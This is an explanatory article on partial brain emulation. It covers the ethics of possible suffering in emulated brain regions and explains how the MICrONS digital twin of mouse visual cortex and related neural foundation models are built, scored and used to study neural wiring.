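# Partial Brain Emulation: Digital Twins of Brain Regions, Neural Foundation Models and the Question of Sentience

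## The idea of emulating only part of a brain

Partial brain emulation is the attempt to reproduce one area of a brain, or a few connected areas, on a computer while leaving out the rest. Neuroscientists already build such models, most often of the mouse's visual cortex, which processes what the animal sees. Whole brain emulation is the much larger project of reproducing nearly all of a brain, which *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines as at least 90% of its neurons. Nobody has a faithful emulation of a mouse brain, let alone a human one. Such an emulation might be able to suffer, which is the main reason to ask whether a partial one could be used instead.

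### Neurons, regions and recordings

Neurons are cells that signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. They connect at synapses, junctions where a spike in one neuron makes the next more or less likely to spike. A fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, a mouse's about 70 million and a human's about 86 billion, according to Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*.

The cortex is the outer sheet of a mammal's brain, and it handles much of perception, planning and voluntary movement. The subcortex is a collection of older structures beneath it. One of these, the thalamus, passes signals from the eyes, ears and skin to the cortex and receives many back. The hypothalamus, just below the thalamus, regulates hunger, thirst, body temperature and stress hormones. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord. It controls breathing, heart rate, waking and sleep, and it relays pain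 signals from the body.

Researchers mostly use calcium imaging to record the activity of large numbers of neurons. Calcium flows into a neuron when it fires, so researchers engineer the animal's neurons to make a protein that glows in the presence of calcium, and film the glow through a microscope. The method records about a million cortical neurons at once in mice, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. But it often takes only 1 to 30 images a second, and it misses individual spikes in many types of neuron.

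Wiring data come from dead brain tissue, which technicians fix chemically, cut into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph with an electron microscope that can show single synapses. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. The largest dense map for the mouse covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The images show very little about the molecules at each synapse, so a modeller with the whole wiring diagram still has to work out how strongly each connection acts.

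These methods help explain why region-level models concentrate on areas such as visual cortex. Visual cortex lies near the surface, where a microscope can reach it, while the hypothalamus and brainstem lie deep. Experimenters can also control what a mouse sees far more easily than how hungry or frightened it is. If most current models leave out the circuits for hunger and pain, that is probably because of these technical limits, not because anyone chose to spare the models hunger or pain. With better instruments, future models could include those circuits.

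### What people want from an emulated brain

Many scientists are drawn to emulation as a way to understand the brain. They could stop a faithful model at any moment, inspect every neuron, change one connection and run it again, which is impossible with a living brain. Clinicians would like a fast way to screen treatments for neurological and psychiatric illness before trying them in animals or people. Zanichelli and colleagues also report the hope that AI systems with an architecture like the human brain's would be easier to align with human values.

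Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) develop that third hope in most detail in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*. They argue that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence, and that humans cope with unfamiliar situations and cooperate with one another to a degree that AI engineers would like to copy. In vision, for example, a change to an image that no person would notice can make an artificial system misread it badly, while human sight is hard to fool in this way. A good enough model of a biological visual system might show why.

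The same authors are wary of copying people in full, because humans wage war and favour their own kind, and an exact copy would inherit these tendencies. They recommend replicating only beneficial properties, such as robust perception. This is a reason to work on parts of brains that doesn't depend on concerns about suffering. Schons came to brain emulation mainly to reduce the risks of advanced AI, but says he is now less certain that it would help, given how fast AI is moving.

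### Why it might be wrong

Zanichelli and colleagues set ethics and consciousness aside in their technical survey, so the terms for the moral question have to come from philosophy. A subject of experience is a being for whom there is something it is like to be in its states. "Something it is like" is the standard phrase for consciousness in this sense, and *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) adopts it. For example, a person smelling smoke has an experience in this sense, while a smoke detector presumably has none.

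Valence is the felt goodness or badness of an experience. Pain, nausea, boredom, amusement and the pleasure of music all have it. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) describes it as the dimension of pleasantness and unpleasantness along which these very different experiences vary. Sentience is the capacity for experiences with valence, though some writers use the word for the capacity for any experience. In principle, a being could be a subject without being sentient if all its experiences were neutral.

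A moral patient is a being that matters morally for its own sake. A wheelchair, by contrast, may matter a great deal, but only because of what it does for the person who uses it (Butlin and Lappas, 2025, *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*). Sentient beings are usually counted as moral patients because suffering is against their interests, and we owe it to them to reduce their suffering where we can. Sentientism holds that sentience is necessary as well as sufficient for being a moral patient, a view that *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) takes as its starting assumption. *Artificial Persons* (2026) lists philosophers who disagree, including some, such as David Chalmers, who think consciousness without any valence is enough for moral standing, and several who doubt that consciousness carries moral weight in itself.

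If a mouse can suffer because of the way its neurons interact, then a program that reproduces those interactions might suffer too. This inference depends on computational functionalism, the thesis that running the right computations is enough for consciousness. Butlin and Lappas point out that this thesis is mainstream but contested. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, for example, argues that consciousness requires life. If Seth is right, no emulation on an ordinary computer can suffer, whether whole or partial, so avoiding suffering is no reason to emulate only part of a brain.

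Anders Sandberg, a philosopher who has written on brain emulation since the 2000s, is one of them. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), he treats the moral status of emulated animals as uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by analogy with real animals. His working rule, as BioEdge quotes it, is to assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly. Gizmodo reported that he has also suggested giving virtual painkillers to virtual mice. Human emulations raise more serious concerns. Sandberg told Live Science in *Uploading the Mind* that flawed early brain scans might produce brain-damaged emulations, which their makers would then have a duty to look after.

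Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, illustrate this worry with a fictional company that builds an emulation called Emma from the scans of thousands of volunteers, averaging many of the settings across them. Emma is incoherent at first, then goes through a long stage that resembles dreaming or psychosis, and thinks clearly only after the equivalent of millions of years of trial and error. The company then starts safety testing, in which it confines Emma, monitors it and changes its goals. Much of the possible harm in this story occurs before the product is finished. Bradley and Saad count a system as meriting moral consideration if there is a non-negligible probability that it is a moral patient.

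Sandberg's rule is clear for a whole emulated mouse but much less clear for an emulated patch of visual cortex, because it is hard to say what mental properties, if any, the original patch of tissue has on its own.

### The case for stopping at a part

Advocates of partial emulation can try to use that gap. The numbered argument below is a reconstruction of their best case, and no single author has put it in these words.

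1. A model of an isolated brain region is not a subject of experience.
2. Even if it were, leaving out the circuits for pain and emotion would keep it from suffering.
3. The way researchers use the model, and its separation from other models, keep this so.
4. The model retains most of the scientific value of emulation.
5. It also retains most of the AI-safety value.

Therefore funders, ethics boards and governments should allow partial emulation where they should not allow whole brain emulation.

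Premise 2 is a fallback for premise 1. If either is true there is no suffering, so a critic has to defeat both. But the fallback works only for people who accept something like sentientism. On Chalmers's view, a subject with no pleasures or pains could still be a moral patient, so the argument would depend entirely on premise 1. There is also reason to doubt that valence arises only in circuits for pain and emotion. Butlin and Lappas mention the proposal that an experience feels good or bad because it has evaluative content, meaning that it represents something as good or bad. Agents evaluate things all the time, so if the proposal is correct, a conscious model that acts on its own evaluations might have valence without any circuit that anatomists associate with pain.

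The premises can be held to a stricter or a looser standard of certainty. Under Bradley and Saad's standard, the chance that a region-level model is a subject must be negligible; it isn't enough that the model is probably not one. A looser standard would require only that the risk be much lower than for a whole brain, and low enough for the benefits to outweigh it. This is easier to meet, but it makes the argument depend more on premises 4 and 5, because the benefits then have to outweigh the remaining risk.

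Premise 3 is included because the first two describe a model at rest on a server, and somebody can later connect that model to a simulated body or to a model of another region. The conclusion would matter most in practice if governments or funders took up proposals for a moratorium on systems that might be conscious, since they would then have to decide which brain models to exempt.

### Two models, and what lies between them

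A network might be trained to predict how 10,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex will respond to a film clip, and similar models already exist. A researcher feeds in the clip, the network returns its predictions, and nothing further happens until the next clip. The network learns a function from the stimulus to the neural response, which Mineault and colleagues write as f(i(t)) → s(t). It has no body, no hunger and no signal for tissue damage, and its outputs do not alter what it receives next. Premises 1 to 3 seem so safe for this network that they hardly need an argument.

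At the other extreme would be an emulation of a complete mouse brain in a virtual body. It would include all 70 million neurons, including those in the brainstem and hypothalamus. The brain would receive signals from simulated skin, eyes and stomach and move simulated legs, which would change what it senses next. This system would lack none of the parts whose absence might ease concern about premises 1 to 3, and it would also be the most valuable to science.

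Nobody has built that mouse, and the nearest thing is a virtual fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a model of about 140,000 neurons, wired according to a real fly's connectome and connected to a simulated body. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, the brain model updates, and a few of its output neurons set commands such as turning or grooming. The body then moves, which changes the sensory input. Brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. The virtual fly finds food, stops to clean its antennae and eats. It looks more alive than it is, since separate controllers that imitate real flies produce the leg movements, and the company acknowledges that hunger, hormones and learning are largely absent. Even so, The Decoder reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years.

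The features that separate the network from the mouse can vary independently, so other models can satisfy some of the premises and not others, and a policy of permitting the network and being very careful with the mouse would not cover them. The University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Japan has announced a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. It leaves out the brainstem and hypothalamus, which is consistent with premise 2, but it is too large for premise 1 to rest on the model being a small fragment. It also has far more scientific promise than the network, because researchers could use it to follow the spread of damage in Alzheimer's disease or epilepsy, and the university lists the study of consciousness among its uses. A detailed model of the brainstem and hypothalamus would be much smaller than the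 cortex model but would contain exactly what premise 2 says to leave out. Researchers could also use the network of 10,000 visual neurons to steer a virtual animal without changing the network itself, which would call premise 3 into question but would not affect the anatomy that premise 2 relies on.

The network is the easiest model to defend on premises 1 to 3 but among the hardest to defend on premise 5. It may well help explain why biological vision is robust, but researchers can't learn much about cooperation from it, because whatever makes animals cooperate is unlikely to be found in 10,000 neurons of visual cortex.

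Neuron counts don't separate the safe models from the worrying ones either. Schons describes a 2024 simulation at Fudan University in China with 86 billion model neurons, as many as a human brain has. Its makers extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show a single cell, so its size is weak evidence that it works like a human brain. A nearly complete mouse model, with 62 million of the animal's 70 million neurons, would fall just short of the 90% threshold and count as partial. Roughly four-fifths of human neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that fine-tunes movement, and the rare people born without one are plainly conscious. An emulation of everything except the cerebellum would be far from "whole" by the 90% rule, but almost every worry about Emma would apply to it.

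## How the digital twin of mouse visual cortex works

The best-developed digital twin of a brain region is a neural network that predicts how neurons in a mouse's visual cortex respond to video. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) built it and describe it in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*. They fitted one version to a mouse whose visual cortex other laboratories then sliced and mapped, so researchers can compare the model's predictions of a neuron's responses with that neuron's shape and connections.

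### One mouse, recorded and then mapped

The mouse was part of MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), a project spread over three main sites. According to *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (MICrONS Consortium, 2025), researchers at Baylor College of Medicine held the mouse's head still above a treadmill and played videos to its left eye while they filmed its visual cortex with calcium imaging. They made 14 recordings in about a week, each with roughly 84 minutes of stimuli. For 64 of those minutes the mouse watched ten-second clips from films, sports footage and computer-generated journeys through a virtual environment, and for the rest it watched artificial moving patterns. The researchers showed six of the clips ten times in every recording to measure how consistently each neuron responded to the same clip. A camera tracked the pupil,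 and a sensor on the treadmill measured running.

The recordings cover an estimated 75,909 neurons in the primary visual cortex, or V1, where most signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, and in three higher visual areas next to it. All are excitatory, meaning they make the neurons they connect to more likely to fire. Inhibitory neurons, which have the opposite effect, did not make the glowing protein, so the recordings don't include their activity.

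The mouse then went to the Allen Institute, where technicians preserved the tissue and cut it into 27,972 slices about 40 nanometres thick. The cutting took 12 days, and people watched in shifts around the clock in case the machine lost several slices in a row. Five electron microscopes took about six months to photograph the slices. Software at Princeton turned the images into the cubic-millimetre connectome mentioned earlier, which has about half a billion synapses. In small patches annotated by hand, the software found 89% of the synapses, and 96% of the synapses it marked were real.

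Nobody has checked most of the wiring by hand. The map is in two parts because the technicians had to change the knife partway through, and proofreaders worked only on the larger part. By September 2024, that part included more than a million corrections. Dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs, hardly needed correcting because the software had already assigned 99% of inputs to the right cell. Axons, the thin fibres that carry a neuron's output, are much harder to trace. Of the 84,035 neurons that the map separates from one another, proofreaders had removed the false joins from the axons of 1,433 and extended those axons to varying degrees. For the project's main study of function and wiring, they had followed the full axon and dendrites of only 85 excitatory neurons. A single axon can need 100 to 1,000 corrections, and a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 a week.

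For a typical neuron, then, the map is good at showing where inputs arrive but poor at showing which cells they come from. Even the best-mapped neurons have gaps. The consortium describes a V1 cell with a complete axon and 1,412 output synapses, a quarter of which end on fragments that nobody has yet attached to a cell.

Researchers also had to work out which glowing cell in the living brain corresponded to which cell in the electron microscope images. Experts matched 15,439 neurons by hand, using blood vessels and cell bodies as landmarks. Two automatic methods produced the same match for about 29,600 neurons, and where experts had also matched one of these neurons, their answer was the same 89% of the time. The dataset has gaps, but Zanichelli and colleagues describe datasets that combine structure and function from the same individual as exceptionally rare.

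Wang and colleagues trained the digital twin on the recordings alone and used the anatomy only afterwards, to test it.

### From the screen to the neuron

The model receives the video shown on the monitor, the mouse's running speed, and the position and size of its pupil. It predicts the activity of every recorded neuron about 30 times a second. The microscope captured only six or seven images a second, so the researchers filled in the values between them to match the video's frame rate. The model has four modules, which Wang and colleagues call perspective, modulation, core and readout.

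The perspective module turns the video on the monitor into a video of roughly what falls on the mouse's retina, which depends on where the mouse is looking. It represents the retina as a grid on a sphere and the monitor as a flat plane whose position and tilt it estimates. A very small network converts the pupil's position in the camera image into three angles of eye rotation. The module then traces a straight line from each point on the retina to the monitor and takes a weighted average of the four pixels around where the line lands.

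Neurons in visual cortex also respond differently when a mouse is running or aroused, and arousal widens the pupils. The modulation module takes in running speed, pupil diameter and how fast the diameter is changing. It passes them through a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries a summary of the past from one moment to the next and has adjustable gates that control how much of the old summary to keep. In this module the summary consists of eight numbers, which are the only part of the model dedicated to the animal's internal state.

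The core contains most of the model's capacity. Its first part is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and successive frames, so a filter can respond to an edge moving in a particular direction. The designers shifted the filters in time so that no prediction depends on frames the mouse had not yet seen. The second part is a larger LSTM laid out like a map of the visual field. It combines the visual features with the eight numbers from the modulation module and with its own previous state. The core outputs 512 numbers for each location in the visual field.

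Wang and colleagues also tried a core with attention, the mechanism behind large language models. It did about as well as the plain version when they had plenty of data, and worse when they had only four minutes of video. Their released code, which includes the digital twin of the MICrONS mouse, uses the version with attention.

The readout module turns the core's output into the activity of particular neurons. Each neuron has a location p in the visual field, a list of 512 weights w and a baseline b. The model looks up the core's 512 numbers at location p, which form a vector h, and computes

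r = exp(h · w + b)

where r is the predicted activity. The dot product h · w is large when the features present at that location are the ones to which the neuron responds, and the exponential keeps the prediction above zero. In this model a neuron amounts to 515 numbers: two for its location, 512 weights and the baseline. The modelled neurons do not send signals to one another, as neurons in a cortex do. Each one takes its value separately from the same core.

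Wang and colleagues trained the four modules together to minimise the Poisson loss, which is the sum of r − y log(r) over all neurons and moments, where r is the predicted activity and y is the recorded activity. The loss is smallest when the prediction is right. If y is 2, for example, a prediction of 2 gives a loss of 0.61, while predictions of 1 and 4 give 1.00 and 1.23. An error of a given size also adds less to the loss when the neuron is very active, which suits neurons because their responses vary more when they fire more. Training with squared error instead made accuracy 9.6% worse.

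### Fitting a new mouse

A recording session lasts about an hour, because mice lose attention and the equipment drifts. One session provides too little data to train a good core, so Wang and colleagues trained a single core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, covering about 66,000 neurons in six visual areas. They then froze the core's parameters. For each new mouse, they attached new perspective, modulation and readout modules to the core and trained only those modules.

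The method assumes that different mice process what they see in much the same way, so a model has to learn only a few things about each mouse, such as how its eyes move and which of its neurons were imaged. The frozen core is the neural foundation model, and the core combined with the modules for one mouse is that mouse's digital twin.

To test whether the shared core helped, Wang and colleagues built two kinds of model for each of four new mice, using 8,000 to 10,000 recorded neurons per mouse. One kind used the frozen core, and the other learned everything from that mouse's data. They repeated the comparison with different amounts of training video, from 4 to 76 minutes.

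### How to score a prediction

A neuron never responds to the same clip in exactly the same way twice, so even a perfect model of how the clip affects the neuron would not match a recording exactly. Wang and colleagues allow for this with the normalised correlation coefficient, CC_norm. They play a clip N times, average the neuron's responses, and correlate that average with the average prediction. Then they divide by the highest correlation that a perfect model could be expected to reach:

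CC_norm = CC_abs / CC_max

CC_abs = Cov(r̄, ȳ) / √(Var(r̄) × Var(ȳ))

CC_max = √[(N × Var(ȳ) − V) / ((N − 1) × Var(ȳ))]

Here r̄ is the average prediction, ȳ is the average recorded response, and V is the variance of the response within a single showing, averaged over the showings.

Suppose a neuron's responses are recorded over ten showings of a clip. The response in a single showing has a variance of 6, but most of this is noise, so the variance of the ten-showing average is only 1.5. The ceiling CC_max is √[(10 × 1.5 − 6) / (9 × 1.5)], or √(9 / 13.5), which is 0.82. If the model's prediction has a correlation of 0.57 with the average response, its CC_norm is 0.57 / 0.82, or about 0.70. The square of this is about 0.49, so the model accounts for about half of the neuron's repeatable response.

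The ceiling is reasonable for judging how well a model captures the effect of a video. But the formula counts everything that changes from one showing to the next as noise, and some of that may be meaningful activity that the video did not cause. A model can therefore score well while missing much of what a neuron does. For the invented neuron, the correlation between the prediction and the response to any one showing would be a little under 0.3.

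### How accurate the digital twin is

The shared core greatly reduced the amount of data the models needed. With the frozen core, less than half an hour of data was enough for the median neuron in every mouse to exceed a CC_norm of 0.65 on natural videos not used in training. Models without the shared core needed more than an hour.

The frozen core also improved predictions for the MICrONS mouse. The researchers had to make all 14 recordings in a short time before the tissue was sliced, so each provided an average of only 42 minutes of training data. Models trained on a single recording reached median scores between 0.48 and 0.65, and the frozen core raised these to between 0.58 and 0.76. By the squaring rule, the twin accounts for between a third and three-fifths of the median neuron's repeatable response, which is very good by the standards of the field but leaves much of the response unexplained.

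Wang and colleagues also tested the models on kinds of stimulus not used in training: still photographs, drifting striped patches, flashing dots, moving noise and fields of moving dots. Earlier models that did well on natural video tended to fail on artificial patterns. The models with the frozen core beat those without it on every kind of stimulus. On the striped patches, they passed a median of 0.55 after 16 minutes of training on natural video, while the others needed over an hour.

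To compare their design with the previous best video model, from 2018, the researchers trained it on the same recordings of V1 in three mice. Its predictions were 25% to 46% more accurate than the older model's. In newer recordings, the new model predicted activity in the higher visual areas about as well as in V1, although neurons in the higher areas respond to more complex features.

Wang and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the model to see which ones mattered. Accuracy fell by 2.3% without the perspective module and by 2.8% without the modulation module. Replacing the filters that span several frames with single-frame filters changed accuracy by less than 1%. They attribute most of the improvement to the amount of training data.

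The twin also reproduces standard laboratory measurements. Many neurons in visual cortex respond best to edges at a particular angle. The researchers measured this preference in three mice and in the models of those mice, across about 30,000 neurons. Among the 11% of neurons with the strongest preferences, the two estimates differed by a median of 4 degrees. When the researchers included neurons with weaker preferences, 43% of the total, the median difference rose to 7 degrees.

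All these tests involved a mouse with its head held still in front of a monitor. Wang and colleagues say they have modelled only parts of the visual system, and only during passive viewing.

### Predicting anatomy from responses

Each neuron's 512 readout weights are a kind of barcode for what it responds to. When the same neuron was recorded twice in the MICrONS mouse, its two barcodes were more similar to each other than to those of its neighbours, so the barcode seems to reflect the neuron rather than the recording session.

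Wang and colleagues tested whether the barcodes carry information about anatomy. A simple classifier given only the weights picked the right visual area out of four 68% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It picked the right type of excitatory cell out of 11 with 32% accuracy, compared with 9% for guessing. Part of this second result may have come from noise, because cell types lie at different depths and images from deeper tissue are noisier. To check, the researchers compared a classifier given only depth with one given both depth and the weights, and the second did significantly better. The weights therefore do carry information about cell type, but a classifier that is wrong about two times out of three can't replace identifying cells under a microscope.

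Other groups in the project used the same barcodes. One predicted details of the shape of dendrites in layer 4, a middle layer of the cortex. Another predicted which neurons connect, beyond what the proximity of their axons and dendrites would suggest, and found that neurons with similar responses tend to connect.

The twin received no anatomical data, so these results are good evidence that its barcodes reflect real differences between neurons. They are much weaker evidence that the core works like a mouse's brain, since it could compute its 512 features very differently. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) finds that predictive accuracy does not fully characterise how digital twins of V1 work internally, and *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) calls the core of Wang and colleagues only a "partial digital twin" in its dynamics.

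### Other neural foundation models

Other groups have used the same design, a large shared network plus a small set of parameters for each individual, with different inputs and outputs. *OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026) extends it to a model of mouse visual cortex that can predict in several directions. POYO, from *A Unified, Scalable Framework for Neural Population Decoding* (2023), predicts what an animal is doing from its recorded neural activity. TRIBE v2, from *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026), predicts human brain scans.

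| Model | What goes in | What comes out | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Video, eye position, pupil size, running speed | Activity of each recorded neuron | The core |
| OmniMouse | Any mix of video, behaviour and neural activity | Activity of other neurons or at later moments, or behaviour | The shared network, when only the parameters for neurons and animals are trained |
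| POYO | Times of individual spikes | The animal's behaviour | The shared network, apart from a new output layer |
| TRIBE v2 | Video, sound and text | fMRI signal across the brain | Three ready-made AI models that process the video, sound and text |

**OmniMouse.** Willeke and colleagues assembled 323 recordings from the visual cortex of 73 mice. The dataset has more than 150 billion neural tokens, each a measurement of one neuron at one moment. The neuron count is 2.3 million in one version of the paper and 3.1 million in the ICLR 2026 conference version. Both counts may include some neurons more than once, because the same cell can appear in several recordings.

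OmniMouse is trained by masking, which means that the network learns to fill in hidden parts of the data. Each training example is a two-second stretch of video, behaviour and activity from up to 4,096 neurons. The target is usually the last second of activity in 3,072 of them. If the network receives only the activity from before that second, it forecasts. If it receives the video, it predicts responses to a stimulus, as the model of Wang and colleagues does. It can also receive the simultaneous activity of other neurons. In other tasks, it decodes running speed and pupil movements from neural activity. Willeke and colleagues trained on 119 such combinations of given and hidden data, so a single network can do all these tasks. The loss for neural activity is the Poisson loss, as in the earlier model.

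OmniMouse's scores are correlations with neural responses to single showings of a video, uncorrected for noise, so they look much lower than CC_norm values and are not comparable with them. The 80-million-parameter version scores 0.25 when it forecasts from past activity alone and 0.34 when it also has the video. With the simultaneous activity of 256 other neurons, it scores 0.29, or 0.37 if it has the video too. The other neurons evidently supply information that the video lacks. Some of what CC_norm treats as noise is therefore activity that neurons share, which is unavailable to a model that receives only the stimulus.

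OmniMouse beat specialised models on every task except decoding running speed, even when all the models were trained on the same eight recordings. For a public competition on predicting responses to video, Willeke and colleagues froze the 80-million-parameter network and trained only the parameters that identify individual neurons and animals. An average of five such models scored 0.33, compared with 0.29 for the previous winner.

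The paper's main finding is that the networks' performance is limited more by the amount of data than by network size. Willeke and colleagues trained networks with 1 million to 300 million parameters. Larger networks predicted neural activity better up to about 80 million parameters and hardly any better after that, but more data kept helping. Increasing the number of recordings from 8 to 323 improved a 5-million-parameter network from 0.25 to 0.32 at forecasting with video, and from 0.59 to 0.69 at decoding behaviour. Larger networks gained more from the extra data than small ones did. A group with more computing power but no new recordings could therefore not expect to do much better.

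Willeke and colleagues suggest that richer datasets might one day bring sudden new abilities, as they say happened with language models. This suggestion rests on an analogy, and their own curves rise smoothly. They also point out a practical obstacle, which is that OmniMouse stores a separate set of parameters for every neuron. These already total 779 million, compared with 80 million in the network that all the animals share.

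POYO and its successors receive neural activity but never the stimulus. *Leveraging unlabelled data for generalizable neural population decoding* (2026) explains that POYO turns each spike into a token that records which neuron fired and exactly when. Extra tokens list all the neurons in the recording, so the network also has information about those that stayed silent. The original POYO trained on 100 sessions and decoded behaviour better than models trained on one session each, especially where a session had few trials. *NeuroLens* (2026) describes adapting it to a new day's recording by freezing the shared network and training only a new output layer and new parameters for the neurons and the day. A related model, from *Neural Encoding and Decoding at Scale* (2025), predicts behaviour from activity and activity from behaviour.

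Some of these models already cover regions far beyond visual cortex. *BrainWideBench* (Andre, Mahato and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them on electrode recordings from 139 mice that were making decisions about what they saw. The recordings cover 276 brain regions, including parts of the thalamus, which electrodes can reach but microscopes can't. Each model was trained on 126 of the mice and tested on the other 13 in three tasks: decoding behaviour, predicting hidden or future activity, and identifying the region a neuron came from. Training on many animals helped, but no model did well on all three tasks. Models tended to do best on tasks close to the ones they had trained on, so they are not yet fully as general as the term "foundation model" implies.

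**Encoders of human brain scans.** TRIBE v2 predicts functional MRI scans, which measure changes in blood flow and so give a slow, blurred picture of neural activity. Three ready-made AI models convert a film's images, soundtrack and words into lists of features, and another network combines these to predict the scan. d'Ascoli and colleagues used an earlier version to win a 2025 competition for predicting brain responses to films. *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* (2026) reports that the released model outputs one value a second for each of 20,484 points on the cortex.

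The dataset for TRIBE v2 has over 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people. The model was trained mainly on 25 of them, each scanned for many hours, and the other 695 were used to test whether it works for new people. Without any retraining, it predicted the average response of a new group better than most individual members' own scans did. In the group with the cleanest data, its correlation with the group average was about 0.4, twice that of the median member. When d'Ascoli and colleagues adapted the model to a new person using up to an hour of that person's scans, its predictions were two to four times as accurate as those of a simpler model trained on that person alone. Accuracy rose as they added training data, with no sign of levelling off.

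TRIBE v2 covers almost the whole cortex and some structures beneath it, where its accuracy is two to three times lower. It covers a larger share of the brain than any of the mouse models here, but it doesn't represent individual neurons. d'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge that fMRI misses the millisecond timing of neural firing and that their model treats the brain as a passive observer.

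## What scientists can learn from a model of one region

Premise 4 is that a model of part of a brain keeps most of the scientific value of emulation. The digital twin of mouse visual cortex is the best test so far, because researchers have used it to make discoveries about real brains. Its main advantage is that researchers can run it on as many images as they like and get a prediction for every neuron, whereas a mouse will watch a monitor for only about an hour per session.

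### Finding the image that excites a neuron most

Experimenters used to find out what a visual neuron responds to largely by guessing. They showed an animal bars, dots and striped patches, and noted which made the neuron fire most. There are so many possible images that they could easily miss the one that would make it fire most.

With a model, they can search for it. The researchers first record a mouse's neurons and fit the model to them. They choose one neuron and give the model an image of random noise. For each pixel, they calculate whether making it slightly lighter or darker would raise the neuron's predicted activity, and they change the whole image accordingly:

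x ← x + η × ∂r/∂x

Here x is the image, r is the predicted activity and η is a small step size. After each step they rescale the image to a fixed contrast, because otherwise the search could raise the prediction just by increasing the contrast. They repeat this until the prediction stops rising. The final image is the neuron's most exciting input, or MEI.

A toy neuron that responds to only two pixels illustrates the search. Suppose its activity is r = exp(0.6x₁ − 0.8x₂), and the contrast rule is x₁² + x₂² = 1. An image with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 gives an activity of 1.82. The search moves towards x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = −0.8, a light pixel beside a dark one, which gives 2.72, the highest value the rule allows. You could work this out directly from the formula, but the real twin has many layers of processing between the pixels and the neuron, so researchers have to search.

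In the last step, the researchers return to the mouse, find the same neurons under the microscope, and show the animal each neuron's MEI along with comparison images. If the model is right, each neuron should respond more to its own MEI than to the comparisons. This step matters because a thorough search can easily find images that excite the modelled neuron but not the real one.

Edgar Walker and colleagues introduced this procedure in 2019 and called it an inception loop. They worked with thousands of neurons in mouse V1, and the synthetic images drove the real neurons better than the comparison images did. Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* that the images that best drive many mouse neurons have complex features quite unlike simple stripes. This was a surprise because textbooks describe V1 neurons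 as detectors of edges and stripes at particular angles.

Later studies used the same kind of model to answer other questions, such as which changes to an image leave a neuron's response as strong as before. These changes are called the neuron's invariances. To find them, researchers search for a varied set of images that all excite the neuron strongly, rather than a single best image, and then see what the images have in common. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* applies this approach to V1. A receptive field is the patch of the visual scene to which a neuron responds, and a "bipartite" field has two parts. The pattern can shift within one part without weakening the response, but it must stay in place in the other.

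Researchers can also hold the image inside the receptive field constant and search only for surroundings that strengthen or weaken the response. The project results listed by the MICrONS Consortium include new principles of how neurons combine information across visual space. Either search would require showing a living mouse far more images than it could sit through.

### Which neurons connect to which

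The twin's most important result so far concerns how neurons are wired together. Earlier studies had found that excitatory neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect, a pattern known as the like-to-like rule. Most of those studies covered only a single layer of V1, and they did not establish why the pattern exists. Nearby neurons often respond to similar things, and their branches meet more often, so they might connect just because they have more chances to. On this view, often called Peters' rule, the geometry of axons and dendrites is enough to explain the wiring.

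Ding and colleagues tested this in the MICrONS mouse. They chose 148 neurons whose axon reconstructions had been corrected by hand, and found 4,811 neurons that received synapses from them and had known responses. They kept only neurons that responded fairly consistently to repeated clips and whose responses the twin predicted reasonably well, which left 144 senders and 3,920 receivers.

They then compared each sending neuron with three groups:

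- neurons that received at least one synapse from it
- neurons with a dendrite that came within 5 micrometres of its axon but formed no synapse with it
- neurons in the same region whose dendrites never came that close

If geometry alone explained the connections, neurons in the first two groups would resemble the sender equally. Within V1, an axon formed only about one synapse for every 0.9 millimetres it ran alongside these neurons' dendrites, which left plenty of room for selection.

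The researchers compared pairs of neurons by their signal correlation, which is high if the same stimuli excite both. The real mouse had seen only six clips repeatedly, too few for a good estimate, so they showed its twin 250 new ten-second clips and correlated the predicted responses. They checked this method in three other mice, which each watched 36 clips ten times. Correlations measured from 30 of those clips served as the benchmark. The twins' estimates were closer to it than direct measurements from the other six clips were.

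Neurons that received a connection from a given neuron responded more like it than neurons that came close to it without connecting, and those responded more like it than neurons that never came close. The pattern held within V1, within the higher visual areas, and for connections in either direction between them. Proximity therefore explains some but not all of the like-to-like rule. The researchers got the same result from the mouse's recorded responses without using the twin, so it doesn't depend on the model being right.

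The next step did need the twin. It stores each neuron's feature weights, which describe what the neuron responds to, separately from the neuron's location in the visual field, so Ding and colleagues could compare two neurons on each property separately. They measured feature similarity by the angle between the two lists of weights, and location similarity by how far apart the two locations are as seen from the mouse's eye.

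They related each measure to the number of synapses per unit of shared path. Leaving out adjustments for the areas involved and for each sending neuron, the model was

log(N / L) = β₀ + β₁ × similarity

where N is the number of synapses between two neurons and L is the length of dendrite that runs within 5 micrometres of the axon. A positive β₁ means that similar neurons form more synapses than others do with the same opportunity.

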